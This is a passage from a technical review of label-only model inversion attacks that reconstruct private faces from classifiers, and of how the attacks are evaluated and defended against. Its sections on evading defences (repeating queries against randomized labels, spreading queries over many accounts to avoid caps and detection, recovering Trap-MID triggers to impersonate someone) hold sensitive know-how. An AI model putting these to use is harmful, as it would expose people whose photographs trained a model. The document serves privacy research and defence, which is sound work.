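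Failed reconstructions therefore have much more in common with the target than random strangers do, but the test does not show whether people could see the similarity. The comparison with random strangers also makes a large gap likely, because a random name would match only about 0.2% of the time among FaceScrub's 530 people, whereas the attack had optimised each reconstruction to get its label. A closer comparison would use photographs of strangers whom the target model mislabels as the target. If the evaluation classifier also labelled many of those as the target, ordinary confusion between similar faces could explain much of the result.

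### A judge from outside the task

Ho and colleagues wanted a judge that had not learned the same classification task, so they used Gemini 2.0, a general-purpose language model from Google that accepts images as well as text. They showed it each reconstruction with four real photographs of the target and asked whether all five images showed the same person. They told it to allow for ageing, lighting, hairstyle and glasses, and to answer only yes or no. They re-evaluated 27 attack setups this way.

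Their *false-positive rate* is the share of Gemini's rejections that the evaluation classifier accepts:

$$\text{false-positive rate} = \frac{\text{rejected by Gemini but accepted by the classifier}}{\text{all rejected by Gemini}}.$$

The last column of the table gives the share of reported successes that are false, calculated from the published rates. This share can be much lower than the rate described above, and the two are easy to confuse. IF-GMI is a white-box attack that also adjusts the generator's intermediate features. MetFaces is a collection of faces from works of art.

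| Attack | Private data, target model | Public data | Attack accuracy | Accepted by Gemini | False-positive rate | Successes that Gemini rejects |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPA | FaceScrub, ResNet18 | FFHQ | 91.39% | 28.37% | 90.09% | 71% |
| IF-GMI | FaceScrub, ResNet18 | MetFaces | 72.50% | 1.56% | 72.21% | 98% |
| KED-MI | CelebA, FaceNet64 | CelebA | 80.53% | 65.73% | 78.40% | 33% |
| KED-MI | CelebA, VGG16 | CelebA | 73.13% | 69.53% | 69.80% | 29% |
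| PLG-MI | CelebA, VGG16 | CelebA | 98.73% | 73.73% | 99.49% | 26% |

PLG-MI has a false-positive rate of over 99%, even though Gemini accepts about three quarters of its reported successes, because the classifier accepts nearly everything PLG-MI produces. In every row, the false-positive rate is within four percentage points of the attack accuracy. For PPA, the classifier accepted 94.58% of the images that Gemini accepted and 90.09% of those that Gemini rejected. If Gemini's answers are right, a classifier that reliably tells real people apart may therefore be almost useless for telling good reconstructions from bad ones.

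The choice of judge can also change which target model looks most exposed. PPA's attack accuracy was about 12 points lower against a MaxViT classifier than against ResNet18, but Gemini accepted slightly more of the MaxViT reconstructions.

### How often Gemini is wrong

On real FaceScrub photographs, Gemini output "yes" for 93.84% of matching sets and 4.41% of non-matching ones. On CelebA, the figures were 94.88% and 8.25%. Changing the reference photographs had little effect on its answers, but rewording the question made the share of "yes" answers for one setup vary by about three percentage points around 29%. Gemini 2.5 gave nearly the same result as Gemini 2.0 in the PPA test, 29.08% against 28.37%.

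Reconstructions were harder to judge. Four people each looked at 300 of them, from ten setups, and Ho and colleagues kept the 215 on which at least three people agreed. The published percentages are consistent with people accepting 62 of these and rejecting 153. Gemini accepted 59 of the 62, but also 35 of the 153 (22.88%).

If those error rates applied everywhere, the true share of likenesses would be

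$$\frac{\text{share accepted by Gemini}-0.229}{0.952-0.229}.$$

This would lower KED-MI's result against FaceNet64 from 65.73% to 59%, and PPA's from 28.37% to 8%. But the error rates vary between setups. Gemini accepted only 1.56% of the MetFaces images, so it cannot have wrongly accepted 22.88% of the failures there. It may also have rejected some of these images for their style, since the prompt did not mention paintings. The corrected figures show only that Gemini's errors could make the attacks look better than they are, as well as worse.

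Gemini accepted 22.88% of failed reconstructions but only 4% to 8% of real strangers, even though it had not learned the target model's task. Many failed reconstructions probably do look somewhat like the target, and people use a different threshold for accepting a match. This weakens the claim that invisible adversarial patterns are the main cause of the false positives.

Another comparison used people's verdicts as the reference. The evaluation classifier had a false-positive rate of 43.70%, while Gemini's was 15.13%, so Gemini was clearly the better judge. However, the classifier's rate was much lower here than most of its rates calculated with Gemini as the reference, which reached 99%. The large differences between attack accuracy and Gemini's verdicts are therefore good evidence that the standard measure is unreliable, but weaker evidence of exactly how many reconstructions are real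 likenesses.

### The label-only test

The supplement to the same study includes one label-only attack, BREP-MI against a VGG16 classifier trained on CelebA. Attack accuracy was 80.94%, and Gemini accepted 72.91% of the reconstructions. All the published rates are consistent with a set of 299 reconstructions, divided as follows.

| | Accepted by the classifier | Rejected by the classifier | Total |
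|---|---|---|---|
| Accepted by Gemini | 178 | 40 | 218 |
| Rejected by Gemini | 64 | 17 | 81 |
| Total | 242 | 57 | 299 |

The classifier accepted 64 of the 81 images that Gemini rejected, a false-positive rate of 79%. It accepted 82% of the images that Gemini accepted, and chance could easily produce that difference in a set this small. The drop of eight percentage points understates how often the two disagreed, because the 40 failures that Gemini accepted partly offset the 64 successes that it rejected.

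Gemini's evaluation also changes how BREP-MI compares with white-box attacks. PLG-MI's attack accuracy is 18 points higher than BREP-MI's on this architecture, but the two are less than one point apart when Gemini judges the reconstructions. KED-MI is about three points behind BREP-MI on the same measure. The margin of error for BREP-MI alone is about five points, so Gemini's results don't distinguish the three attacks. Full access to the classifier may have raised attack accuracy without producing many more recognisable faces.

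This is a single test, and its attack accuracy is surprisingly high. Earlier experiments with BREP-MI on the same architecture gave 63.33% and 57.40%, and Ho and colleagues do not explain the difference. LOKT runs PLG-MI on its surrogates, so its 20-point lead over BREP-MI could shrink in the same way, but this is an inference because they did not test LOKT. LOKT's reconstructions have to work on the target model and the evaluation classifier as well as on the surrogate. This might filter out features specific to one network, or it might favour misleading features that many networks share. People preferred LOKT's faces to BREP-MI's, which suggests that at least part of its lead reflects differences people can see.

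### Does distance from the boundary reduce false positives?

There is a reasonable argument that BREP-MI's reconstructions do show the private person. A reconstruction that depends on a fragile pattern should lose its label when the face changes moderately, and BREP-MI rejects a point if any of the 32 faces sampled around it loses the label. BREP-MI also never follows the target model's gradient, which in ordinary classifiers consists mostly of changes that don't look like changes to a face. *Confidently Wrong* adds some support from white-box attacks. On a two-dimensional slice of an undefended classifier's latent space, confidence in the target was high only in a small area around the target identity. As the attack raised that confidence, the reconstructions moved steadily closer to the private photographs. In such a classifier, moving a reconstruction towards the part of the decision region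 where its label is most secure should also move it closer to the person.

The opposing argument is that a large sphere could fit among faces that look nothing like the target. A Type I example differs greatly from the real person but keeps the label, so it need not lie near a boundary. A classifier has to assign every stranger's face to one of its classes, so the target's decision region can include many such examples. *Confidently Wrong* found something similar in three kinds of defended classifier, where high confidence spread over broad areas far from the target. White-box attacks reached nearly full confidence in those areas and stopped improving while their images still looked like other people. Kahla and colleagues also suspected that BREP-MI overfits to the target model when its spheres become very large.

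The available figures do not show that boundary repulsion reduces false successes. On VGG16, Gemini rejected 26% of BREP-MI's reported successes, the same share as for PLG-MI and slightly less than the 29% for KED-MI. If the sphere test removed many false successes, BREP-MI's share should have been clearly lower. The test could still help, since the attacks differ in other ways, including their generators. A better experiment would have a judge assess BREP-MI's images from each radius, to see whether the share of false successes falls as the sphere grows.

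### A different evaluation classifier

Even two classifiers trained on the same people can give the same reconstructions very different scores. Smith, Torp and Breuer (2026), in *Adaptive Model Inversion Attacks Generalize a Privacy-Robustness Tradeoff*, scored reconstructions from white-box PPA attacks twice, once with a standard Inception-v3 classifier and once with an adversarially trained version. The second should rely more on visible facial structure, because adversarial training discourages the use of faint patterns. They also measured the distance between the reconstructions and the private photographs in the features of FaceNet, a face-recognition network. The table shows their results for three ResNet-152 classifiers trained on FaceScrub.

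| Target model | Standard evaluator | Adversarially trained evaluator | FaceNet distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 82.3% | 46.3% | 0.806 |
| Weaker adversarial training | 67.6% | 93.4% | 0.758 |
| Stronger adversarial training | 43.0% | 90.1% | 0.849 |

The standard evaluator ranks the ordinary classifier as the most exposed, while the adversarially trained evaluator ranks it as the least exposed by a wide margin. Attack accuracy can therefore be too low as well as too high. Smith and colleagues treat neither evaluator as ground truth. Each gave its best scores to a target model trained in a similar way, so both the 90.1% and the 82.3% may include mistakes shared by evaluator and target. The distances support the adversarially trained evaluator's result for the model with weaker adversarial training, whose reconstructions were the closest to the private photographs, but not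 for the model with stronger adversarial training.

The effect also depends on the data, so researchers cannot correct old results by subtracting a fixed amount. For an ordinary classifier trained on CelebA, the score was slightly higher with the adversarially trained evaluator (51.8%) than with the standard one (45.9%).

### Distance, realism and human judgement

Many papers report a distance alongside attack accuracy. If $\phi$ turns an image into a list of features, the distance from a reconstruction $x'$ to the private photographs $D_c$ of person $c$ is

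$$d(x') = \min_{x\in D_c}\lVert\phi(x')-\phi(x)\rVert.$$

Unlike attack accuracy, the feature distance distinguishes a near miss from a complete failure, but it depends on the choice of $\phi$. Nguyen and colleagues take the features from the evaluation classifier, so an image that misleads the classifier can also get a shorter distance. The two measures still disagree sometimes. When Nguyen and colleagues attacked FaceNet64 through T-ACGAN's classifier head, LOKT had a higher attack accuracy than BREP-MI, but its images were slightly farther from the private photographs (1,299 for LOKT and 1,284 for BREP-MI). The ensemble version of LOKT did better on both measures.

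A distance also needs a threshold before it can show whether two faces match. *From Measurement to Mitigation* (2026) uses one in its tests of a neighbouring attack, which reconstructs faces from the feature lists that recognition systems store. A reconstruction succeeds if

$$\frac{\phi(x')\cdot\phi(x)}{\lVert\phi(x')\rVert\,\lVert\phi(x)\rVert}\ge\tau,$$

where $x$ is the real photograph and $\phi$ comes from a face-recognition model other than the one under attack. The threshold $\tau$ is the value at which the model wrongly accepts and wrongly rejects equal shares of the validation pairs. The study averages the success rates from two such models. This procedure would suit label-only attacks well, because a face can match nobody and the judging model need not have trained on the private identities. An attack could still mislead both recognition models, and error rates measured on real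 photographs may not hold for generated faces, as Gemini's did not.

Other common measures provide little information about identity. *SoK* (2025), a benchmark of data reconstruction attacks, separates measures of a whole set of images from measures of single images. The main measure for sets is the Fréchet inception distance (FID), which compares the features of the reconstructions as a group with those of real photographs. A generator could score well on it by producing realistic images of strangers. The measures for single images compare a reconstruction with a particular photograph, pixel by pixel or patch by patch. On a CelebA classifier trained on 20,000 images, reconstructions from the early attack MI-Face had a structural similarity of 0.023, where 1 means identical, and a mean squared error of 0.126, equivalent to a typical error of about a third of the full brightness range. Those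 scores are poor, but an excellent likeness could also score badly if its pose or lighting differed from the photograph's.

Human studies come closest to testing whether a reconstructed face is recognisable. The human study comparing LOKT with BREP-MI only ranked the two attacks. The 2015 study tested recognition more directly by asking workers to pick the person from a line-up and letting them answer that the person was not there. No published line-up study covers BREP-MI or LOKT.

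### One person or a typical dog

Even a reconstruction that resembles the private photographs reveals only what they have in common. If the label is one person's name, the photographs share that person's face, but if the label is "dog", the reconstruction reveals almost nothing about any particular dog.

*Membership Inference Attacks against Machine Learning Models* (2016) demonstrated the second case by inverting a classifier of ten everyday categories, including planes, cats and trucks. The results were unrecognisable, and the best vaguely resembled an average of the images in the class. The attack failed partly because it did not use a generator. When Ho and colleagues adapted PPA to a classifier of 100 everyday categories, Gemini accepted 45% of the reconstructions. Modern attacks can therefore produce recognisable images of objects such as trucks, but these images are not private records.

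Some classes fall between these cases. *Data-Free Model-Related Attacks* notes that a typical example from a medical class might depict a rare condition and so reveal something sensitive about the people in the training data. A typical image may be close to one patient's scan if the class contains scans of only two or three patients, but if thousands share the label, it mostly shows what the disease looks like, which is also shown in textbooks.

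Even when each class is a single person, the standard experiments do not measure harm directly. They use CelebA, a set of celebrity photographs, and anyone who knows a celebrity's name can already find a picture. The attack reveals more when the named person has no public photographs, or when the labels are staff numbers and a reconstructed face would show whose number it is.

### Is a class-level likeness a privacy breach?

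*Membership Inference Attacks against Machine Learning Models* argues that model inversion does not necessarily breach anyone's privacy. In the warfarin study, the attacker inferred a patient's genetic marker from the link between genes and dose. That link is a scientific fact that also holds for patients whose data the model never used, and the inference was only about 4% more accurate for patients in the training set. According to the paper, a reconstructed face can be recognisable when each class is one person, but it is not an image from the training set. The paper cites a 2016 essay by the computer scientist Frank McSherry, *Statistical inference considered harmful*, for a fuller version of the argument.

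Bun, Desfontaines and colleagues (2021), in *Statistical Inference is Not a Privacy Violation*, defend the general principle with an example about smoking. Medical studies established that smoking causes cancer, so anyone who learns that Mr S smokes can conclude that he has a higher risk. The studies did not violate his privacy, because the conclusion would be the same whether or not he took part. They argue that if such inferences counted as violations, science would be a privacy attack.

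The same test gives a different answer for the face classifier. If all of one person's photographs are removed before training, the classifier has no label for that person and nothing from which to learn the face, so the attacker can no longer reconstruct it. The likeness therefore depends on that person's data in a way that Mr S's cancer risk does not. But removing only one of thirty photographs would probably change the reconstruction very little. The attack can therefore expose a person without exposing any single photograph. Whether it breaches a record depends on whether "record" means one image or everything held about one person. Differential privacy, which formally limits how much any one record can affect a model, also requires choosing between these definitions.

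*An Overview of Privacy in Machine Learning* (2020) makes a similar objection, that inferred features describe a class and not the training data unless the training sample is the entire class. Read literally, this exception would not cover a face classifier trained on thirty photographs of someone, because those are not every possible photograph of that person. But the attack is revealing because every photograph in the class shows the same person, whether or not the training set includes them all.

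Data protection law also concerns individuals. *Algorithms that Remember* (2018) discusses these attacks in the context of that law and describes model inversion as recovering information from a training set about people who also appear in another dataset the attacker holds. For a face classifier, that second dataset could be a list of names that match the labels.

*SoK* (2022), a survey of formal definitions of privacy attacks, describes attribute inference as a measure of the risk to people in the training set, and model inversion as a measure of the harm that publishing the model does to the wider population. It calls it debatable whether that harm is a privacy risk at all. This description of model inversion fits the warfarin model, which exposes patients inside and outside the training set almost equally. It fits a face classifier poorly, because an attacker can look up by name only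 the faces of people whose photographs trained it.

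## Defences at the interface and in training

Returning only the top label is itself a defence against attacks that need scores. Wang, Zhang and Jia (2020), in *Improving Robustness to Model Inversion Attacks via Mutual Information Regularization*, call it a "trivial defense", since the classifier stays just as accurate and honest users lose only the confidence information. BREP-MI and LOKT still work against it, and against any defence that rounds the scores or adds noise to them without changing the top class, because none of these changes the predicted label. The survey *Privacy Leakage on DNNs* (2024) points out that altering the output also fails against an attacker who has the model itself and can read the unaltered scores.

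To stop a label-only attack, the owner has to change some of the labels the classifier returns, restrict queries, or train the classifier so that its labels reveal less about its classes.

### Random labels

The simplest way to change labels is *randomized response*. The service returns the predicted label with probability $p$ and otherwise returns another label chosen at random. *Robust Privacy* tested this defence on the CelebA classifier against which BREP-MI had scored 73%. With $p=0.95$, the classifier's accuracy was 95.4% and the attack still succeeded for 71% of the targets.

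BREP-MI's search can tolerate some wrong labels because it can repeat a failed test. If each query returns the correct label with probability $p$, a sphere that lies entirely inside the decision region passes the 32-point test with probability $p^{32}$, which is 19% for $p=0.95$ and 0.6% for $p=0.85$. BREP-MI allows up to 1,000 rounds at each radius, so at least one success is almost certain at either value. With $p=0.75$, the chance of passing within 1,000 rounds falls to about 10% and the published attack would probably stall, but the service would also answer one in four honest requests wrongly.

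An attacker could also adapt by submitting each image several times. Wrong answers are spread over 999 other names and rarely repeat, so even with $p=0.65$, the most common answer out of nine is correct more than 99% of the time. This would take nine times as many queries. If the service stored its answer to each image, the attacker could change one pixel before resubmitting. Honest users submit a photograph only once, so they would still receive the wrong answers.

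### Randomized smoothing

*Randomized smoothing* makes labels more stable instead of less. The service adds random noise to the submitted image many times, classifies every noisy copy and returns the most common label. If $h$ is the original classifier, the smoothed classifier is

$$g(x)=\arg\max_c \Pr[h(x+\xi)=c],\qquad \xi\sim\mathcal N(0,\sigma^2 I),$$

where $\sigma$ is the strength of the noise. The next table shows how BREP-MI did in *Robust Privacy* when the service used 100 noisy copies per query.

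| Noise strength $\sigma$ | Classifier's accuracy | BREP-MI's success rate |
|---|---|---|
| No smoothing | 100% | 73% |
| 0.03 | 100% | 44% |
| 0.05 | 98.4% | 21% |
| 0.06 | 95.0% | 17% |
| 0.08 | 81.6% | 8% |

At $\sigma=0.1$, the attack's success rate fell to 4%. Accuracy was probably even lower than at $\sigma=0.08$, where a fifth of the answers were already wrong. The most useful setting is $\sigma=0.05$, which blocked most of the attack and reduced accuracy by 1.6 points.

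Accuracy may fall further on new photographs than it does in the table. The test used 1,000 photographs, one per person, and the undefended classifier labelled all of them correctly. That would be surprising for photographs it had not trained on, since a similar CelebA classifier that Nguyen and colleagues trained had an accuracy of 86%. Smoothing also takes much more computation, because it runs the classifier 100 times for each answer. With only ten copies at $\sigma=0.08$, accuracy was 78.3% and the attack's success rate was 12%.

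### What smoothing does to the boundary

Smoothing comes with a mathematical guarantee, but the guarantee does not cover model inversion. If the most common label has a probability of at least $p_A$ under noise and every other label has at most $p_B$, the smoothed label cannot change within a distance of

$$R=\frac{\sigma}{2}\big(\Phi^{-1}(p_A)-\Phi^{-1}(p_B)\big)$$

from the image, where $\Phi^{-1}$ is the inverse of the standard normal cumulative distribution. Someone who sees only the label therefore cannot tell which image within that distance a user submitted. This protects the user's image. In model inversion, the attacker submits the image and already knows it, so the evidence that smoothing protects the training data is purely experimental.

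*Robust Privacy* attributes the experimental result to the same stability, because BREP-MI estimates its direction from label changes and none occur within the protected distance. But that distance is much smaller than BREP-MI's steps. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, $\sigma=0.05$, and all 100 noisy copies agree, the service can certify a radius of at most about 0.085 at 99% confidence. Changing every value in a 64-by-64 colour image by 1% of the brightness range, which few people would notice, moves the image by a distance of 1.1. The faces on one of BREP-MI's spheres differ by far more than that. Stable labels also do not stop the search, because BREP-MI enlarges the sphere whenever all 32 labels agree.

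Smoothing cannot remove the boundary either. As long as the service returns more than one label, the label must change somewhere, and the protected distance shrinks to zero there. With a two-class linear classifier, the noise is equally likely to push an image towards the boundary or away from it, so the majority label is always the original one, and BREP-MI would get the same answers as without smoothing.

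Curved boundaries do move. Suppose the target's decision region is a ball of radius 6 in the space of 12,288 pixel values. Noise with $\sigma=0.05$ moves almost every copy by about $0.05\sqrt{12{,}288}\approx5.5$, nearly at right angles to the line from the centre. A noisy copy then stays in the ball only if the original image is within

$$\sqrt{6^2-5.5^2}\approx 2.3$$

of the centre. The region shrinks from a radius of 6 to about 2.3, and at $\sigma=0.06$ it disappears. In the first case the attacker would find it much harder to draw a first match, but the centre would not have moved.

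Something similar may explain the experiment's result, but the success rate alone cannot confirm it. BREP-MI may have failed to find first matches, stalled at small spheres, or reached large spheres around the wrong faces. More queries or different settings could overcome the first two problems. Only the third would mean that the smoothed labels no longer guide the attack to the right face. The attack ran with its recommended settings, so the 21% success rate measures how well smoothing stops an attacker who does not know about it.

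An attacker who does know about it may even gain information. If the service draws new noise for each query, an image near the boundary gets different labels on different attempts. With two classes, a class predicted for each noisy copy with 55% probability wins a vote of 100 copies about 84% of the time. By repeating the query, the attacker can estimate how far ahead the class is, which is the kind of score the owner meant to withhold. The owner can prevent this by computing the noise from the image, so that the same image always gets the same label.

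Smoothing may be less effective against attacks that copy the classifier. *Robust Privacy* also trained a student network on the labels of a smoothed classifier of small colour photographs. As the noise grew stronger, the student became less accurate, but so did the smoothed classifier. The paper concludes that smoothing can hide details around a single query while leaving the classifier's overall behaviour open to copying. LOKT starts by copying the classifier, so it might also work against smoothing. However, the experiment did not include LOKT, and copying a ten-class photograph classifier is very different from reconstructing a face.

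### Limiting and watching the queries

*Robust Privacy* recommends query budgets against copying, and these would also hinder BREP-MI. In the 2022 CelebA run, attack accuracy was only 23% after 1,200 queries, so a cap at that number would block most reconstructions by someone with a single account. An attacker with fifty accounts could still make the full 60,000 queries for one person. The cap must also be high enough for honest customers, and a company that checks faces at a door may need thousands of queries a day.

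A provider could instead look for suspicious query patterns by converting each submitted face into a feature vector with a face-recognition network and flagging accounts that send long runs of similar faces. BREP-MI's final failed rounds would be easiest to detect. The attacker could make detection harder by cutting those rounds short, alternating between several targets or splitting the queries among accounts. Honest use can also look suspicious, since a door camera submits images of the same employees every day.

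Checking for similar queries would miss some label-only attacks. LOKT spreads its queries over every person in the classifier, and the diffusion attack sends ordinary photographs of many people. To stop both, a provider would have to limit the total number of queries across accounts. The limit would have to be low, because the diffusion attack needs only about 196,000 queries to train its model.

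### Why differential privacy does not hide a face

Some defences act during training. The best known is *differential privacy*, the formal limit on any one record's influence. A training algorithm $\mathcal M$ is $(\varepsilon,\delta)$-differentially private if, for any two training sets $S$ and $S'$ that differ in one record and any set $A$ of possible models,

$$\Pr[\mathcal M(S)\in A]\le e^{\varepsilon}\Pr[\mathcal M(S')\in A]+\delta.$$

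Smaller values of $\varepsilon$ give stronger protection. For neural networks the usual algorithm is DP-SGD, which limits the size of each training example's gradient and adds random noise.

If each photograph counts as a record, the guarantee covers the removal of one photograph. Removing all 30 photographs of a person raises the factor from $e^{\varepsilon}$ to $e^{30\varepsilon}$. Even with $\varepsilon=1$, this is about $10^{13}$, which places no practical limit on what the model can reveal about the person's face.

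Treating all of a person's photographs as one record would close this gap, but the classifier could then no longer recognise people. If a classifier trained without Alice's photographs gives her name to a picture of her 0.1% of the time, one trained with them could do so at most 0.27% of the time with $\varepsilon=1$ and a negligible $\delta$, or 15% of the time with $\varepsilon=5$.

Wang and colleagues reach a similar conclusion with a guessing game. An algorithm trains a model either on real data or on data in which faces and names are unrelated, and the attacker examines the model to guess which data was used. If the best attacker does no better than chance, the model cannot help anyone link a name to a face. More generally, if the best attacker guesses correctly with probability $g$, the advantage that any inversion attack gains from this link is at most $2g-1$.

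The two training sets generally differ in all $n$ records. With $\delta=0$, differential privacy therefore guarantees only that

$$g\le\frac{e^{n\varepsilon}}{1+e^{n\varepsilon}}.$$

To keep $g$ at or below 55% with 30,000 photographs, $\varepsilon$ would have to be about 0.000007. Wang and colleagues say that such small values rule out any useful computation, so they conclude that differential privacy cannot stop inversion in a useful model.

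The theorem does not fully support that conclusion. It shows that differential privacy offers no useful guarantee here, but attacks could still fail without one. The guessing game is also very easy to win, because an attacker with one labelled photograph of each of several people can check whether the model recognises them, without reconstructing anyone. Every useful face classifier would fail this test, including one that resisted inversion.

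Wang and colleagues compared two CelebA classifiers with test accuracies of about 81%, one trained with differential privacy and one with their own defence, MID. White-box reconstructions from the differentially private classifier retained many of the target's facial features, while those from the MID classifier looked almost completely different from the target.

*Robust Privacy* provides the evidence for label-only attacks. With the least noise, DP-SGD lowered BREP-MI's success rate from 73% to 44% while the classifier kept 97.3% accuracy. More noise lowered the success rate to 17%, but also reduced accuracy to 61.7%. Smoothing achieved the same 17% success rate with 95.0% accuracy.

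In this experiment, $\varepsilon$ ranged from 3.25 million to 115 million, so the formal guarantee was meaningless and any protection came from other effects of the training. DP-SGD needs a separate gradient for each example, so the researchers replaced batch normalization, which rescales each example's features using the others in its batch, with group normalization, which does not. Some of the drop from 73% to 44% may come from that change or from the new training run. Training an otherwise identical classifier without noise would have shown how much.

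### Penalising information: MID and BiDO

MID discourages the classifier from revealing more about its input than the task requires. It adds a penalty to the usual training loss:

$$\min_f\; \mathbb E[L(y,f(x))]+\lambda\, I(X;\hat Y).$$

Here $I(X;\hat Y)$ is the mutual information between the input and the model's output, and $\lambda$ is the weight of the penalty. This quantity is hard to compute for a neural network, so Wang and colleagues instead penalise the information that reaches a noisy intermediate layer. The output cannot contain more information about the input than that layer does. BiDO also reduces the dependence between inputs and intermediate features, while strengthening the dependence between those features and the labels.

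Such a penalty can remove little information from a hard label. If 1,000 people appear equally often and the classifier is nearly always right, its labels must carry nearly $\log_2 1{,}000\approx10$ bits about the input. Reducing that amount means making more mistakes. The penalty can remove much more from the confidence scores, which a label-only attacker does not see. It may still protect against label-only attacks indirectly by changing the shape of the decision regions.

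Nguyen and colleagues attacked both kinds of defended classifier. The first row gives their results for an undefended one.

| CelebA classifier | BREP-MI | LOKT | BREP-MI's queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| FaceNet64, undefended | 73.93% | 93.93% | 17.98 million |
| MID | 39.20% | 60.33% | 18.25 million |
| BiDO | 37.40% | 60.73% | 18.39 million |

Both defences roughly halved BREP-MI's attack accuracy, but LOKT still reached about 60%. A model owner who tested only BREP-MI would badly underestimate the remaining risk. The defences increased the number of queries BREP-MI needed by only about 2% and did not change LOKT's.

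The measured protection depends on which undefended classifier is used for comparison. Against another one, VGG16, BREP-MI scored 57.40%, only 18 to 20 points more than against the defended models. Lower accuracy in the defended models may explain part of the difference. Smith and colleagues later trained a set of CelebA models whose accuracy was 84.5% without a defence, 80.2% with MID and 74.7% with BiDO.

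### Trap-MID and false shortcuts

Trap-MID tries to mislead the attacker instead of removing information. Liu and Chen (2024), in *Trap-MID*, give each class $y$ a faint pattern $k_y$, called a trigger, and train the classifier to return that class for any image containing it. They blend the trigger into an image $x$ as

$$\Pi_y(x)=(1-\alpha)x+\alpha k_y,$$

where $\alpha$ sets its strength. The classifier learns from ordinary photographs with their correct labels and from photographs of anyone at all with a random person's trigger and that person's label. An attacker looking for images of person 12 may then find a stranger's face with person 12's trigger.

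The trap works only if the attacker's generator can produce the trigger. Liu and Chen therefore train a discriminator to detect triggered images and adjust the triggers to evade it. They also crop, shift or otherwise alter the training images so that the triggers still work after such changes. Their theory compares $\delta$, how much more strongly the classifier responds to triggered images than to real ones, with $\epsilon$, how far triggered images differ from ordinary images. If $\delta$ is larger than $\epsilon$, triggered images are on average more likely results of the attacker's search than private ones. Liu and Chen say this does not guarantee that the trap will work against every attack.

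BREP-MI's attack accuracy against Trap-MID was 0%. Without a defence, it found starting points for the target identities in 553 rounds of random sampling. With Trap-MID, it had found them for only 942 of 1,000 identities after 820,000 rounds, about 1,500 times as many. The 58 missing identities alone cannot explain the 0% accuracy, which suggests that the starting points it did find were also of little use. They may have contained triggers, in which case moving deeper into the decision region would have strengthened the trigger instead of the likeness to the target.

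No other defence described here has done as well against BREP-MI, but an attacker who knows about the triggers could change the generator or choose starting points differently. LOKT would be an informative test because its generator learns to produce whatever gets the requested label. It might learn the triggers, or find real faces that BREP-MI's random draws miss.

The defence also creates a security risk. A trigger makes the classifier label anyone's photograph as one particular person. If the classifier controls access to a building, someone who recovers a trigger could use it to impersonate an employee.

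### Storing the model with fewer digits

Quantization reduces the precision of a model's weights and internal values, usually to save memory and computation. Liu and Zhu (autumn 2026) tested whether it also reduces inversion, including label-only inversion. The next table shows BREP-MI's results for palmprint classifiers of 50 people.

| Precision | Classifier's accuracy | BREP-MI's strict success |
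|---|---|---|
| Full | 99.01% | 20% |
| 8 bits | 98.03% | 30% |
| 6 bits | 98.03% | 18% |
| 4 bits | 60.10% | 20% |

The success rates correspond to 10, 15, 9 and 10 people, so chance could explain the differences. At 4 bits the classifier was almost useless to honest users, yet BREP-MI succeeded as often as at full precision. On this evidence, quantization alone does not defend against BREP-MI.

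Liu and Zhu's analysis suggests this is because the label stays the same if quantization changes every class probability by less than half the gap between the two highest. Quantization is therefore least likely to change the labels of images with large gaps, and BREP-MI tries to find these images.

Their own method sets each layer's precision separately and limits how far the classes spread apart while it recovers accuracy. For an iris classifier covering 150 people, an average precision of about 4.5 bits lowered BREP-MI's strict success from 66.00% to 63.33% (four fewer people) and the classifier's accuracy from 95.2% to 92.8%.

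Adding a second defence had a much larger effect. *Stealthy Shield Defense* (Zhuang, Yu and colleagues, 2025) alters the classifier's output probabilities to reduce what they reveal about an input beyond its class. Together with quantization, this lowered strict success to 37.33% (39 fewer people) and accuracy to 87.6%. Since accuracy fell, the defence must have changed some of the top labels, which is the only way it could have affected BREP-MI.

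### Tests with better attacks

A low success rate can mean that the classifier reveals little or that the attack had the wrong settings. Smith and colleagues investigated this in October 2026, using only white-box attacks. They kept the defended classifiers and the generator fixed and changed how the attack PPA optimised its images. They replaced PPA's loss function with cross-entropy or a variant, and increased the learning rate tenfold. The table shows attack accuracy for several classifiers trained on FaceScrub. Negative label smoothing is a training method that encourages extreme confidence.

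| Training | Standard PPA | Best of the attacks tried |
|---|---|---|
| No defence | 82.3% | 96.9% |
| MID | 39.1% | 59.0% |
| BiDO | 75.4% | 87.6% |
| Trap-MID | 40.1% | 87.3% |
| Negative label smoothing | 10.5% | 69.2% |
| Mixup | 48.8% | 90.6% |

Trap-MID's protection almost disappeared in this setting. It held up better on CelebA, where attack accuracy rose from 9.2% to 30.2%. We cannot predict from these figures how BREP-MI would perform, because it uses neither a loss function nor gradients from the target model. However, they show that a defence can look strong because nobody has adapted the attack to it. The label-only results for smoothing, MID, BiDO and Trap-MID all come from unadapted attacks.

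Some classifiers are overconfident about strangers' faces, which stalls white-box attacks before they reach the target and explains part of this pattern. *Confidently Wrong*, from November 2026, found this overconfidence in classifiers trained with BiDO, negative label smoothing and MIDRE, which blanks out parts of the training photographs. These tests also covered only white-box attacks.

The researchers tested this explanation by dividing a defended model's logits by a constant. Raising the constant from 4 to 35 lowered the model's average confidence on strangers from 0.90 to 0.37, and attack accuracy rose from 29% to 84%. The predicted labels did not change, so the classifier's accuracy stayed the same.

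A label-only attack would therefore have produced the same result throughout. Overconfidence can block an attacker who follows confidence scores, but not one who sees only labels. BiDO must also do something besides making the model overconfident, since it made the label-only attacks BREP-MI and LOKT less successful.

*Confidently Wrong* recommends Mixup, a training method that blends two photographs and their labels in the same proportions. In its tests on FaceScrub, Mixup reduced PPA's accuracy from 85.93% to 10.93% and lowered classifier accuracy by 1.75 points, without making the model overconfident. But the attacks used their original settings. A month earlier, Smith and colleagues had raised attack accuracy against their own Mixup classifier from 48.8% to 90.6% by adapting the attack. The two teams trained different models, so their results don't directly contradict each other, but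 Mixup needs testing against an adapted attack before anyone relies on the 10.93% figure. Neither team tested Mixup against label-only attacks.

Smith and colleagues also found that classifiers whose labels resist small, deliberate changes to an image tend to leak more to white-box attacks. Randomized smoothing aims for the same resistance, yet BREP-MI did worse against smoothed classifiers. This may be because the attacks differ, or because smoothing stabilises an ordinary classifier's answers without retraining it to use visible features. Testing LOKT and a version of BREP-MI adapted to smoothing on the same smoothed classifier would help to separate these explanations.
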